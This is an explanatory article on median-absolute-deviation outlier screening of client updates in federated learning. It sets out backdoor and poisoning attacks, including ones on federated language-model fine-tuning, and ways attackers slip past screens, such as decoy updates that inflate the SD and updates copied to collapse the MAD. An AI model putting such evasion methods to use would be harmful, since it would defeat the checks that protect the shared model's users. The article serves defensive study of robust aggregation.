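# The median absolute deviation as an outlier rule for flagging anomalous models in federated learning

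## How a server screens models submitted by many clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. A central server sends the current model to the owners, called clients, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results. This keeps the data more private than pooling it would, but any client can send the server a harmful model. A common way to guess which models are harmful is an outlier rule based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of a set of numbers from their own median. The server gives each model a score, takes the median of the scores, and flags any model whose score is more than a few MADs from that median.

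McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named federated learning and set out its standard procedure. They worked at Google and wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without uploading any of it. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the bank WeBank among the users of federated learning. Medicine is another candidate because, as Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, patient records sit in separate health systems that cannot easily pool them, even when there are many patients.

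### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, w.
2. Each chosen client i trains its copy on its own nᵢ examples, usually for a few passes, and ends up with a changed model wᵢ.
3. The client returns wᵢ or, equivalently, its update uᵢ = wᵢ − w.
4. The server averages the m updates it has received and adds the result to w.

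In federated averaging, the plain version of step 4, clients with more data count for more:

new w = w + (n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + nₘuₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

The server then starts the next round from the new w.

By design, the server never sees a training example. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), credits this design with reducing privacy risks, but it also prevents the server from checking the clients' work. Li, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *FedLNS* that the server cannot see the inputs, the labels or the training procedure. A client that trained on deliberately wrong labels returns a list of numbers as long as everyone else's, and so does a client that did no training and made the numbers up.

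Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update to the server. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues stressed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that this makes it impossible to check individual submissions for anomalies. The MAD rule therefore requires the server to have access to each model separately, which gives clients less privacy because an update can leak information about the data used to train it.

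Honest models also differ from one another because clients train on different data. One person's phone holds pictures of dogs and another's holds pictures of receipts, so neither collection represents the whole population. Client data that come from different distributions are called non-IID, where IID stands for "independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues treated non-IID data as a defining property of federated learning. Such data make attackers harder to spot, since an unusual model may only reflect a client's unusual data.

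### What an attacker can do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes availability attacks, which degrade a machine learning model on all inputs, from integrity attacks, which change its behaviour on a chosen few. The integrity attack that matters most here is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be a white square in the corner of a picture, or something that occurs naturally, such as a car of a certain colour.

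A server that tests its model on held-out examples will notice an availability attack, because accuracy drops. A backdoored model passes the same test, because the test examples do not contain the trigger. In language models, a test of quality alone can also miss harmful training that involves no trigger. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated federated fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) of Meta's language model Llama3.1-8B, with 20% of the clients training on harmful material. In one pairing of datasets, a rule-based safety score fell from 90.8 to 60.8, while the score for conversation quality rose slightly, from 2.72 to 3.18.

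Plain averaging gives a single attacker remarkable power. Take ten clients with equal amounts of data, and one of the model's many weights. Nine honest clients each want to raise it by 0.1. The attacker wants it to fall by 0.5, and submits −5.9:

(9 × 0.1 − 5.9) / 10 = −0.5

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines submissions using a fixed weighted sum that gives every client a nonzero weight, one bad client can force any result. In this literature, "Byzantine" describes a participant that may behave arbitrarily. Their attacker knows what everyone else submitted, but an attacker who only wants to break the model doesn't need to know this. In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) had three of ten clients send large random noise while the group trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes. Plain averaging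 finished with an accuracy of 0.094, about the same as guessing.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same arithmetic to plant backdoors. Their attacker trains a model that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor, then scales up the update so that it survives the averaging. The large update should be easy to catch. But *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates this kind of model replacement as less realistic in practical systems than a slower method, in which malicious clients build up the backdoor over several rounds of updates, none of which needs to be enormous.

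Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, thought that published attacks assumed unrealistically many malicious clients. These attacks assumed control of up to 25% of clients, which for Gboard's roughly one billion installations would mean 250 million phones. The researchers considered 0.1% a practical figure for attackers who corrupt training data and 0.01% for those who manipulate the model directly. At those levels, plain averaging still produced working models, although the 0.01% attack cut accuracy on FEMNIST, a handwriting benchmark, from 83.4% to 73.4%. Capping the size of each update protected models about as well as far more elaborate defences.

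That is a serious argument against heavy screening in very large phone networks, but the study covered only attacks on general accuracy, not backdoors. It also has little bearing on a group of ten or twenty clients, where one compromised member is 10% or 5% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that contracts and professionally maintained software make such attacks unlikely in small groups of banks or hospitals. Whether to rely on that is a judgement about the members that cannot be made from statistics computed on their models.

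### From submitted models to flags

A server that screens models does so after receiving them and before averaging them. It computes one score for each model, then uses the median and MAD of the scores to measure their centre and spread. It flags any model whose score is more than k MADs from the median, where k is the multiplier. In the simplest version, it then averages only the unflagged models.

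Suppose the median score is 4.0, the MAD is 0.5 and k is 3. The band then runs from 2.5 to 5.5, so the server flags a model with a score of 9. "Three MADs" is ambiguous throughout the literature because some authors use the raw MAD, as in this example, and others use the scaled MAD, which is the raw MAD times 1.4826.

*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) uses the MAD rule in nearly its textbook form. The server reduces each update to a short list of statistics, including its overall size, the share of its entries that are close to zero, and how its size is spread over the layers of the network. A client's score is the distance between its list and the median list. The server flags clients whose scores exceed the median score by more than k raw MADs, with k typically between 2 and 3, and averages the other clients' updates. There is no lower cutoff, because a model unusually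 close to the centre is not suspicious.

For other scores, low values are the dangerous ones. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) score each update by how much it changes accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, and reject it if its score is more than 3.5 scaled MADs below the median.

The procedure takes little computation, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas for rules that compare every pair of updates it grows with the square of that number. The server also does not need to know how many attackers there are, unlike with Multi-Krum, a well-known rule that keeps the updates closest to their neighbours.

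A screen's false-flag rate is the fraction of honest models it flags, and its miss rate is the fraction of attackers' models it accepts. A wider band lowers the false-flag rate but raises the miss rate or, at best, leaves it unchanged. Shrestha and Joshi measured both rates with 50 clients that trained a model to read handwritten digits. In the runs with attackers, 20% of the clients trained on systematically wrong labels.

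| Setting | False-flag rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attackers, moderately uneven data | 10.1% | – |
| 20% attackers, moderately uneven data | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| 20% attackers, very uneven data | 23.1% | 11.5% |

An update had to pass both the MAD rule and a second test of its direction and size, so these figures measure the two tests together. Uneven data more than doubled both error rates.

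Honest clients outnumber attackers, so many flags can be wrong even when the rates in the table look good. An average round in this experiment had eight honest clients and two attackers. The rates imply that almost 30% of all flags landed on honest clients when the data was moderately uneven, and about half when it was very uneven. Mahdavi and colleagues report that roughly 80% of their flags were correct, so about 20% landed on honest clients. A flag is therefore evidence against a client, but a server that treats it as proof will punish many honest clients.

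### What the rule takes for granted

The MAD rule compares the submitted models with each other rather than with a known good model, so it works only if honest models are the majority in the round and resemble one another more than they resemble the attackers' models.

The standard condition is that the attacker share, ε, must stay below one half. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this as a limit of (n − 1)/2 attackers among n clients, rounded down, so at most nine out of twenty. If attackers with similar scores make up more than half of the round, the median is one of their scores, and the honest models become the outliers.

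The share of attackers in each round matters, and it varies because clients are selected at random. Shrestha and Joshi drew ten clients per round from a population of fifty that contained ten attackers. On average, two of the ten were attackers, but the chance of drawing five or more was about 1.8%. Over 100 rounds, honest clients would be expected to lack a majority in one or two, even though they made up 80% of the population. Tao and colleagues guard against such rounds by skipping the averaging step when nearly all the submissions look malicious, which they judge with a classifier trained in advance on examples of good and bad updates. The MAD rule compares submissions only with one another, so it can fail to flag anything in a round full of attackers.

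The resemblance condition gets less attention and is probably harder to meet. Non-IID data make honest models differ more from one another, so a malicious model can more easily pass as honest. In Fenaux and colleagues' theory, outlier detection improves as the distance between malicious and honest updates grows, and any detector that accepts updates at all will accept a backdoor whose distance is small enough. Their attacks based on this principle broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of twenty, and in some cases with one. They deliberately made the pessimistic assumption that the attacker sees all the honest updates before choosing its own.

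Al-Masri is more optimistic, and argues that an attacker who stays inside the accepted range can do no more harm than an unusual honest client. This is plausible for attacks on overall accuracy, but the argument covers only a single attacker who does not collude, and no experiment supports it. The results of Fenaux and colleagues are a reason to doubt that it applies to backdoors.

### Where the method appears now

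In 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues found that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use. The MAD rule appears mostly in research prototypes, many of which modify it. Al-Masri's version, intended for sensors and household devices, keeps outliers but gives them less weight once their scores exceed the median by three scaled MADs. This kept accuracy at 0.72 when three of ten clients sent noise. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) applies a cutoff of two scaled MADs to the labels in the training data rather than to submitted models.

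The newest use of screening is in fine-tuning language models. Clients often train only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and send only those to the server. Mahdavi and colleagues tested their screen on an image model with LoRA and expect it to work on large language models too. Defences usually assume that most clients are honest and that honest clients' updates lie close together, but Tao and colleagues doubt that this holds for LoRA updates. In their tests with 30% malicious clients, plain averaging gave a safety score of 51.7, the best of seven established defences gave 61.7, and their own trained classifier gave 91.9.

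Li and colleagues also use the median and the MAD, but their server examines only the parameters of the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. It expresses each client's changes to these parameters as distances from a median in MAD units. It then uses statistical clustering, rather than a fixed band, to determine whether the clients form one group or two. In tests with 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, the resulting language models predicted text better than those from any of six competing methods.

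## Why the mean and standard deviation miss attackers who act together

An outlier rule can also use the mean and standard deviation (SD) in place of the median and MAD. The server flags any model whose score lies more than two or three SDs from the mean, where the SD is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. This rule can catch a lone attacker, but it fails against several attackers with similar scores, because those scores raise the mean and, above all, the SD.

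### Ten scores from one round

Suppose ten clients submit models, and a higher score means a more unusual model. The eight honest clients score

0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4

and two attackers score 5.0 and 5.2. Anyone looking at the list would pick out the attackers. But the mean of all ten scores is 1.895 and the sample SD is about 1.70, so the two-SD limit is about 5.29 and both attackers pass.

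The honest scores alone have a mean of 1.09 and an SD of 0.20, which puts both attackers more than 19 SDs above the mean. Including the attackers' scores makes the SD more than eight times larger. The server would have flagged either attacker alone, because the limit drops to 4.16 without the score of 5.2 and to 4.31 without the score of 5.0. Statisticians call this masking, which means that outliers inflate the measure of spread used to find them, so that they or other outliers go undetected.

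More extreme attackers are no easier to catch. If the two scores were 50 and 52, the limit would rise to 53.2 and both would still pass. Removing the flagged models and running the rule again doesn't help either, because the first pass flags no models.

Statisticians knew about this problem long before federated learning. *The Breakdown Points of the Mean Combined with Some Rejection Rules* (1985) studied procedures that reject outliers before averaging, and discussed masking. In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (1993), a booklet for quality-control engineers, Iglewicz and Hoaglin gave an example much like the one above. Eight of their ten numbers lie between 2.1 and 2.6. The other two, 8.2 and 8.3, are obvious outliers, yet they are only 1.87 and 1.91 SDs from the mean. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* describes a formal test based on the largest distance from the mean in SDs, and recommends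 other tests if there may be more than one outlier.

### Two limits on how far out a score can be

Part of the trouble is the small number of clients. In a sample of n scores, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n sample SDs from the mean. To see why, take a score at distance d above the mean:

1. The distances from the mean add up to zero, so those of the other n − 1 scores add up to −d.
2. The squares of those other distances add up to at least d²/(n − 1), the value they reach when all the other scores are equal.
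3. All n squares therefore add up to at least d² + d²/(n − 1), which equals d² × n/(n − 1).
4. Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root shows that the SD is at least d√n/(n − 1), so d is at most (n − 1)/√n SDs.

For ten clients the limit is 2.85 SDs, so a server that flags models more than three SDs from the mean will never flag any. It needs at least 11 clients, for which the limit is 3.02. Iglewicz and Hoaglin credit this result to Shiffler, who used it in 1988 to show that a four-SD outlier cannot exist in a small data set. The smallest sample that can contain one has 18 values.

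Adding clients does not solve the problem if attackers make up a large enough share of them. Suppose the honest models all score close to one value, and the attackers, with share ε, all score close to another value a distance D higher. The mean is then εD above the honest scores, which leaves the attackers (1 − ε)D above the mean. The SD, now dividing by n, is D√(ε(1 − ε)). In units of the SD, each attacker's distance from the mean is

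(1 − ε)D / (D√(ε(1 − ε))) = √((1 − ε)/ε)

D cancels, so the attackers at 50 and 52 were no easier to catch than those at 5.0 and 5.2. The rule catches the group only if √((1 − ε)/ε) is greater than the cutoff k, which means ε must be less than 1/(1 + k²). With k = 2, the rule stops working when attackers reach 20% of the round, as they do in the running example. With k = 3, it stops working at 10%.

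This limit still applies when the attackers' scores are spread out. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any set of scores can lie k or more SDs above the mean. With ten clients, a rule that flags scores more than two SDs from the mean can therefore flag at most one high score per pass.

### The case for the three-sigma rule

Some federated defences use the mean and SD anyway. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives perhaps the fullest argument for this, and a revised version for a 2026 workshop keeps the rule. The paper's system, CustodianFL, first checks whether any model points in a very different direction from the previous global model or from the same client's last submission. If one does, the server computes every model's distance from the previous global model and removes those whose distance is more than λ sample SDs above the mean. It never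 removes a model for having a small distance.

The researchers justify this with the three-sigma rule, according to which about 99.7% of values from a normal distribution lie within three SDs of the mean. They expect honest distances to be roughly normal because of the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution. A model's distance combines thousands or millions of parameters, so irregularities in individual parameters should average out. Random noise in training should help too. They conclude that the chance of flagging an honest client is at most

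e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

The argument for using the mean and standard deviation (SD) has some merit. If everyone is honest and the distances are normally distributed, the mean and SD describe the distribution completely, and the server can predict its false-flag rate, which is about 0.15% at λ = 3. Han and colleagues also wanted clients to be able to verify the screening with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. They point out that their calculations are mostly linear and therefore easy to convert into the form these proofs require.

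In Han and colleagues' tests, when 10% of clients were attackers who sent random or all-zero weights, accuracy stayed close to that of an attack-free run and well above that of the competing defences. It was also fairly stable when 20% or 40% of clients sent random weights. But the system did not use three sigma in these tests. Han and colleagues tried λ from 0.5 to 3 with four attackers among ten clients, found that 0.5 worked best, and made it the default. At that setting, the server removed every model from the random-weight attackers and no honest ones.

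With ten clients, a cutoff of λ = 3 sample SDs above the mean cannot remove any of them. Four attackers with similar scores, far above the rest, would each be only 1.16 sample SDs above the mean, so any cutoff of 1.5 or more would miss them too.

The theoretical argument fails when some submissions are malicious. The central limit theorem may describe honest clients' distances, but attackers choose theirs. The proof treats the mean and SD as those of a normal distribution, while the algorithm estimates them from all the submissions, including the malicious ones. The bound also covers only false flags, not missed attackers. Han and colleagues suggest that normality becomes more plausible with 30 or more clients, but a larger sample brings only the *average* of the clients' scores closer to normal. It doesn't change the distribution of individual scores.

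Lowering λ to 0.5 also loses the low false-flag rate that made three sigma attractive. The bound rises to 70%, and the actual rate for normal scores is 31%. In the running example with both attackers present, a cutoff of 0.5 puts the limit at 2.74, which separates the two groups. With only the eight honest clients, the limit drops to 1.19 and the server removes three of them. CustodianFL's first stage is designed largely to prevent this by skipping the removal step when nothing looks suspicious. In tests with four attackers among ten clients, it correctly detected whether an attack was under way at least 93% of the time.

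Even a low cutoff is vulnerable to a decoy. Suppose one attacker submits a model that scores 52 and the other still scores 5.0. The limit at λ = 0.5 becomes 14.6, so the server removes the decoy and accepts the other attacker's model. A second pass would catch the second attacker, but the algorithm makes only one. For any positive λ, raising the decoy's score raises the limit without bound. The mean and SD have a breakdown point of zero, meaning that one bad value can push either of them arbitrarily far, however large the sample. None of the four main attacks in Han and colleagues' tests included such a decoy.

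### Replacing only the mean

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, took a half-way position. Their defence, LASA, measures distance from the median but still divides by the SD:

(score − median) / SD

They call this the "median-based Z-score" and describe it as robust. The name is easy to confuse with Iglewicz and Hoaglin's modified Z-score, which replaces both the mean with the median and the SD with the MAD.

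LASA first sets the smallest 30% of each update's entries to zero. It then computes two scores for each layer, the layer's overall size and the share of its non-zero entries that are positive. If either score is too far from the median, the server drops that client's version of the layer but may keep the client's other layers.

Using the median does help. As long as attackers are a minority, the median stays with the honest scores, so a distant, tight group is the full distance D from the centre instead of (1 − ε)D. In units of the SD, that is

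D / (D√(ε(1 − ε))) = 1/√(ε(1 − ε))

This is smallest at ε = ½, where it equals 2. The table compares the two methods, using the SD with divisor n. The sample SD gives slightly lower figures in small rounds.

| Attacker share | SDs from the mean | SDs from the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 25% | 1.73 | 2.31 |
| 30% | 1.53 | 2.18 |
| 40% | 1.22 | 2.04 |

A cutoff well below 2 SDs catches a distant, tightly clustered minority of any size, while a cutoff of 3 misses the group once its share passes about 13%. In the running example, the median is 1.15 and the attackers are 2.27 and 2.38 SDs above it, so the server flags both at a cutoff of 2 and neither at 3.

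Xu and colleagues tested LASA with cutoffs between 1 and 2 and with attackers making up 25% of clients. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, LASA's average accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 53.1% for plain averaging under the same attacks and 89.7% for plain averaging with no attack. The two filters seem to account for nearly all of the improvement, since in a separate comparison over six tests, average accuracy was 86.2% without the step that zeroes small entries and 86.3% with it.

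LASA was much less accurate with looser cutoffs. In the ByzMean attack, half of the attackers submit models only slightly different from honest ones, while the other half submit models that pull the overall average to where the first half's models are. On FEMNIST, LASA's accuracy under this attack was 84.1% with a cutoff of 1 on the sign score, 77.4% with a cutoff of 2, and 28.3% with a cutoff of 3. Against attackers who added large random noise, raising the cutoff on size from 2 to 4 reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 69.4%. By the formula, a distant group containing a quarter of the clients scores only 2.31, so cutoffs of 3 and 4 would miss such a group. Real attackers need not form one tight, distant group and can score lower than the table suggests, as the drop in accuracy at a sign-score cutoff of 2 illustrates.

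The decoy also still works when distance is measured from the median in SDs. With attackers at 5.0 and 52, the median remains 1.15 but the SD is 16.0, so the attacker at 5.0 is only 0.24 SDs from the median and passes even at a cutoff of 1. ByzMean resembles this tactic because its extreme models can mask its subtle ones, yet LASA withstood it at tight cutoffs. This may be because subtle models do little damage to overall accuracy even when the server accepts them. LASA's result is weaker evidence about backdoors, which need not affect overall accuracy.

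### What newer defences divide by

Some defences, including ones against backdoors, still use the half-way score, which replaces the mean with the median but keeps the standard deviation. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) introduced AlignIns, which applies this score to the direction of each update and to the signs of its largest entries. Its default cutoffs are 1.0. In tests on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, raising both cutoffs to 2.0 increased the success rate of a standard backdoor attack from 1.7% to 57.5%. For an attack that limits how far the malicious model can stray, the rate rose from 2.3% to 81.3%.

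These experiments used 20 clients by default, 20% of them malicious. A distant, tight group of that size would score about 2.5 and exceed a cutoff of 2, so these attackers must have been closer to the honest clients or more spread out. Tightening the rule by lowering only the direction cutoff to 0.5 increased the second attack's success rate to 63.6%, possibly because the server discarded honest models and so gave the remaining attackers more weight. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, every combination of cutoffs kept both attacks' success rates below 1%, so a cutoff that suits one task may not suit another.

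Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, use the same score with cutoffs of 1.0, and also call it robust. With half of the 20 clients malicious, a standard backdoor succeeded 4.2% of the time on a benchmark of clothing images, compared with 98.3% under plain averaging. This doesn't show that the SD is a safe measure of spread, because their method also trains honest clients to produce more similar updates and caps the size of the updates it accepts. Their proof of robustness covers only attacker shares below one third. When exactly half the clients are malicious and each group is tight, the median lies midway between the groups, so honest and malicious models all score about 1, which is the cutoff.

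Other recent defences have dropped the SD as their main measure of spread. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) sets its thresholds with a MAD multiplier of 3. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) divides by the scaled MAD, and uses the SD only when the MAD is zero. *Defending the Edge* (2025) uses the median and the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, on the grounds that a malicious minority cannot control them. This is true of the median, but attackers who make up more than a quarter of the round can move the upper quartile, and so the interquartile range, as far as they like. The MAD can tolerate a larger minority, and in the running example it is small enough for the server to flag both attackers.

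## How the median absolute deviation is computed and what it withstands

The server computes the MAD in three steps:

1. Sort the scores and take their median, M. With an even number of scores, M is the average of the middle two.
2. Find each score's distance from M, ignoring whether the score lies above or below it.
3. Take the median of those distances, |xᵢ − M|. This is the raw MAD.

In the running example, the fifth and sixth of the ten scores are 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.15. The sorted distances from it are

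0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.35, 3.85, 4.05

The middle two absolute deviations are 0.15 and 0.25, so the raw MAD is 0.20 and the scaled MAD is about 0.297. A band of two scaled MADs on each side of the median runs from about 0.56 to 1.74. All eight honest models fall inside it, and the server flags both attackers, whose scores are 13.0 and 13.7 scaled MADs above the median.

The decoy that defeated the standard deviation (SD) does not work against the MAD. If the attacker at 5.2 moves to 52, or to 52 million, its distance is still the largest of the ten, and the middle two distances stay the same. The attackers' presence does widen the band a little. Without them, the median would be 1.075, the raw MAD 0.15 and the upper limit 1.52.

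Gauss described the median absolute deviation in 1816, but statisticians usually trace its modern use to Hampel's work on robust estimation. SAS's *The UNIVARIATE Procedure* credits it to a 1974 paper by Hampel. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes Huber's later description of it as the "single most useful ancillary estimate of scale". "Ancillary" fits its role in screening, where the server uses the spread only to judge distances.

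### Where the factor 1.4826 comes from

The raw MAD is the distance from the median within which half the scores lie. For a normal distribution, that distance is a fixed fraction of the SD, σ. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal value is at most z, and d for the raw MAD:

1. Half the values lie within d of the centre, so Φ(d/σ) − Φ(−d/σ) = ½.
2. The curve is symmetric, so Φ(−d/σ) = 1 − Φ(d/σ), which gives 2Φ(d/σ) − 1 = ½.
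3. Therefore Φ(d/σ) = ¾, and d = Φ⁻¹(0.75) × σ ≈ 0.6745σ.
4. Turning this round, σ = d / 0.6745 ≈ 1.4826d.

The factor only changes the units, so a server flags the same models at 2 scaled MADs as at 2.97 raw MADs. Mahdavi and colleagues use 2 to 3 raw MADs, which is only 1.35 to 2.02 scaled MADs. The raw and scaled MADs are easy to mix up in software. For example, AMPL's *Robust Scale Estimates* documents `gsl_stats_mad0` for the raw MAD and `gsl_stats_mad` for the scaled one.

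*Insufficient Gibbs Sampling* (2023) points out that other distributions need other factors. The factor is 1.15 for a uniform distribution, in which all values in a range are equally likely, and 2.04 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. No factor can convert the MAD of a Cauchy distribution to an SD, because its tails are so heavy that its SD does not exist. If honest scores are not normal, the scaled MAD still measures their spread but no longer estimates their SD.

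Even for normal scores, the scaling factor is exact only in large samples. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, simulated ten million normal samples of each size from 2 to 100. The scaled MAD was on average 17.8% too low with five values, 8.7% too low with ten, and 1.6% too low with fifty. They recommend dividing the scaled MAD by a correction factor, which is about 0.913 for ten values. In the running example, this would raise the scaled MAD from 0.297 to 0.325.

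### How many bad scores it takes to break it

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of bad values that can push it arbitrarily far. A measure of spread can fail in two ways. It explodes when bad values make it grow without limit, so the band includes every model. It implodes when they shrink it to zero, so the band narrows to the median and the server flags almost every other model. *Robust Statistics, Part 1* (Rousseeuw, 2019) takes the breakdown point of a measure of spread to be the smaller of the fractions needed to cause these two failures.

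| Measure | Breakdown point | Efficiency on normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | 100% |
| Median | 50% | 64% |
| SD | 0% | 100% |
| Interquartile range | 25% | 37% |
| MAD | 50% | 37% |

The MAD has a breakdown point of 50%, which an example with ten scores can show. If four scores are enormous and the other six are honest, the median lies between honest scores. Six of the ten distances from the median are then modest, including the middle two, so the MAD is modest as well. A fifth enormous score makes both the median and the MAD large. If the honest scores are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 and the five attackers all score 100, the median is 50.55 and the raw MAD is 49.45. With a cutoff of two scaled MADs, the rule then passes every model, including the attackers' models.

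Park and colleagues define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of bad values that an estimate can withstand, which is 40% for ten scores. Rousseeuw defines it as the smallest fraction that can ruin the estimate, which is 50%. Under either definition, the estimate can withstand four bad scores in ten but not five.

The interquartile range tolerates a smaller share of attackers than the MAD because they can all fall on the same side. Lancaster University's *An Introduction to Robust Statistics* explains that it could tolerate 50% if the anomalies fell evenly above and below, but the breakdown point describes the worst case. The MAD ignores direction, so attackers gain nothing by gathering on one side. If the client at 1.4 in the running example were a third attacker with a score of 5.1, the median and the raw MAD would stay at 1.15 and 0.20, and the server would flag all three attackers.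 The interquartile range, computed by the usual interpolation, would rise from 0.36 to 3.06. If the server used that range to estimate the SD and set the upper limit two SDs above the median, the limit would be 5.69 and all three attackers would pass.

If an estimate of the centre shifts by the same amount as the data whenever all the data shift, its breakdown point cannot exceed one half. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, illustrate why with the numbers 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 and the same three numbers with a large amount λ added. The data don't show which three are genuine. Davies and Gather add that knowing in advance the range in which the true value lies can raise the breakdown point to as much as 100%. A server that has only the round's own scores lacks this knowledge.

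Implosion gets less attention than explosion, but attackers can exploit it without reaching the breakdown point. Suppose the two attackers in the running example copy the honest score of 1.1 instead of scoring above 5. The median becomes 1.1 and the raw MAD halves to 0.10. The two-scaled-MAD band now runs from 0.803 to 1.397, so the server accepts the attackers and flags the honest clients at 0.8 and 1.4. Ties among honest scores make this easier. Davies and Gather give the MAD's breakdown point as one half minus the largest share of the data with the same value, so if 30% of the scores are identical, the breakdown point drops to 20%.

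### What one score can do, and what the protection costs

The breakdown point describes wholesale contamination. For the effect of a small amount, statisticians use the influence function, which Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Mix a tiny fraction ε of values at the point x into a distribution, measure how far the estimate moves, and divide by ε:

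influence at x = limit, as ε → 0, of (estimate with contamination − estimate without) / ε

For standard normal data, the influence of a value x on the SD is (x² − 1)/2, which has no upper limit. Its influence on the scaled MAD stays between −1.167 and 1.167, however large x is, because it depends on whether x lies further out than the typical distance, but not on how much further.

If 1% of a large set of otherwise normally distributed scores lies ten SDs above the centre, the SD rises by 41% and the scaled MAD by about 1.2%. If that 1% lies a thousand SDs out instead, the SD rises to almost a hundred times its original value, while the increase in the scaled MAD is still about 1.2%.

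The MAD resists outliers but is less precise than the SD when there are none. In large normal samples, the variance of the scaled MAD is 2.70 times that of the SD, an efficiency of 37%. A server using the MAD therefore needs scores from about 270 honest clients to estimate their spread as precisely as the SD does from 100.

Federated rounds are often much smaller than that. With ten normal scores, Park and colleagues' simulations imply a standard error of 34% of the true SD for the scaled MAD, compared with 23% for the ordinary SD. That is an efficiency of 47%, which is higher than the large-sample 37% partly because the scaled MAD tends to come out too small in samples this size, and this also makes it vary less. Correcting both estimates for bias lowers the efficiency to about 42%. A band meant to reach two SDs from the median might well reach 1.2 in one round and 2.5 in the next, only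 because different honest clients took part.

In another of their simulations, the MAD was less accurate than the SD on clean data but much more accurate when one value was far off. They used each to estimate three times the standard deviation, whose true value was 3, from ten groups of five normally distributed values, and then shifted one of the fifty values. With no shift, the mean squared error was 0.12 for the SD and 0.31 for the MAD, after correcting both for bias. With a shift of 50, the error rose to 47 for the SD but only to 0.37 for the MAD.

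Perfectly normal data are also the best case for the mean and SD. Hampel's survey *Robust Estimation* considers data in which 10% of the values come from a normal distribution three times as wide as the rest, which is mild contamination compared with an attack. The mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, below the median's, and the variance loses even more. Honest clients with uneven data rarely produce a clean normal curve, so the MAD's 37% efficiency on normal data overstates what a server loses by using it. If the loss is still too high, other estimators have the same breakdown point. One of them, Qₙ, which Rousseeuw and Croux proposed in 1993, has an efficiency of 82%.

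### The calculation needs no distribution, but the false-flag rate does

The server can compute a median and a MAD from any list of numbers, and apart from ties, both have the same breakdown point whatever the shape of the honest scores' distribution. But the fraction of honest models outside a band of given width depends heavily on that shape, so the common recommendation to use the MAD rule for data of any distribution is only half right. The table gives this fraction for a very large round with no attackers and a band of two scaled MADs on each side of the median.

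| Distribution of honest scores | SD divided by raw MAD | Honest models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.15 | 0% |
| Normal | 1.48 | 4.6% |
| Exponential (one long tail) | 2.08 | 12.0% |
| Laplace | 2.04 | 12.8% |
| Cauchy | none | 20.7% |

In the exponential case, the rule flags only models with high scores, because the band extends below the lowest possible score. Rousseeuw and Croux criticized the MAD for its low efficiency and for measuring distance the same way on both sides of the median, which suits skewed data badly. Many of the scores that servers use are distances, which cannot fall below zero and often have a long upper tail.

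Chebyshev's inequality limits how many scores can lie several SDs from the mean, but no such limit applies to the MAD. If every client is honest but 51% have almost identical scores and the other 49% have quite different ones, the MAD is close to zero and the server flags nearly half of the clients. Two groups of hospitals with different scanners could produce scores like these.

The server can't easily check the shape of the distribution from the scores it has. Rousseeuw's course gives an example with the logarithms of ten incomes, nine of them between 9.5 and 10.5 and one at 15.21. The scaled MAD makes the last look like an extreme outlier, but Rousseeuw cautions that all ten might come from a single long-tailed or skewed distribution, and that a much bigger sample would be needed to tell. A server with ten clients in a round likewise has too few scores to tell.

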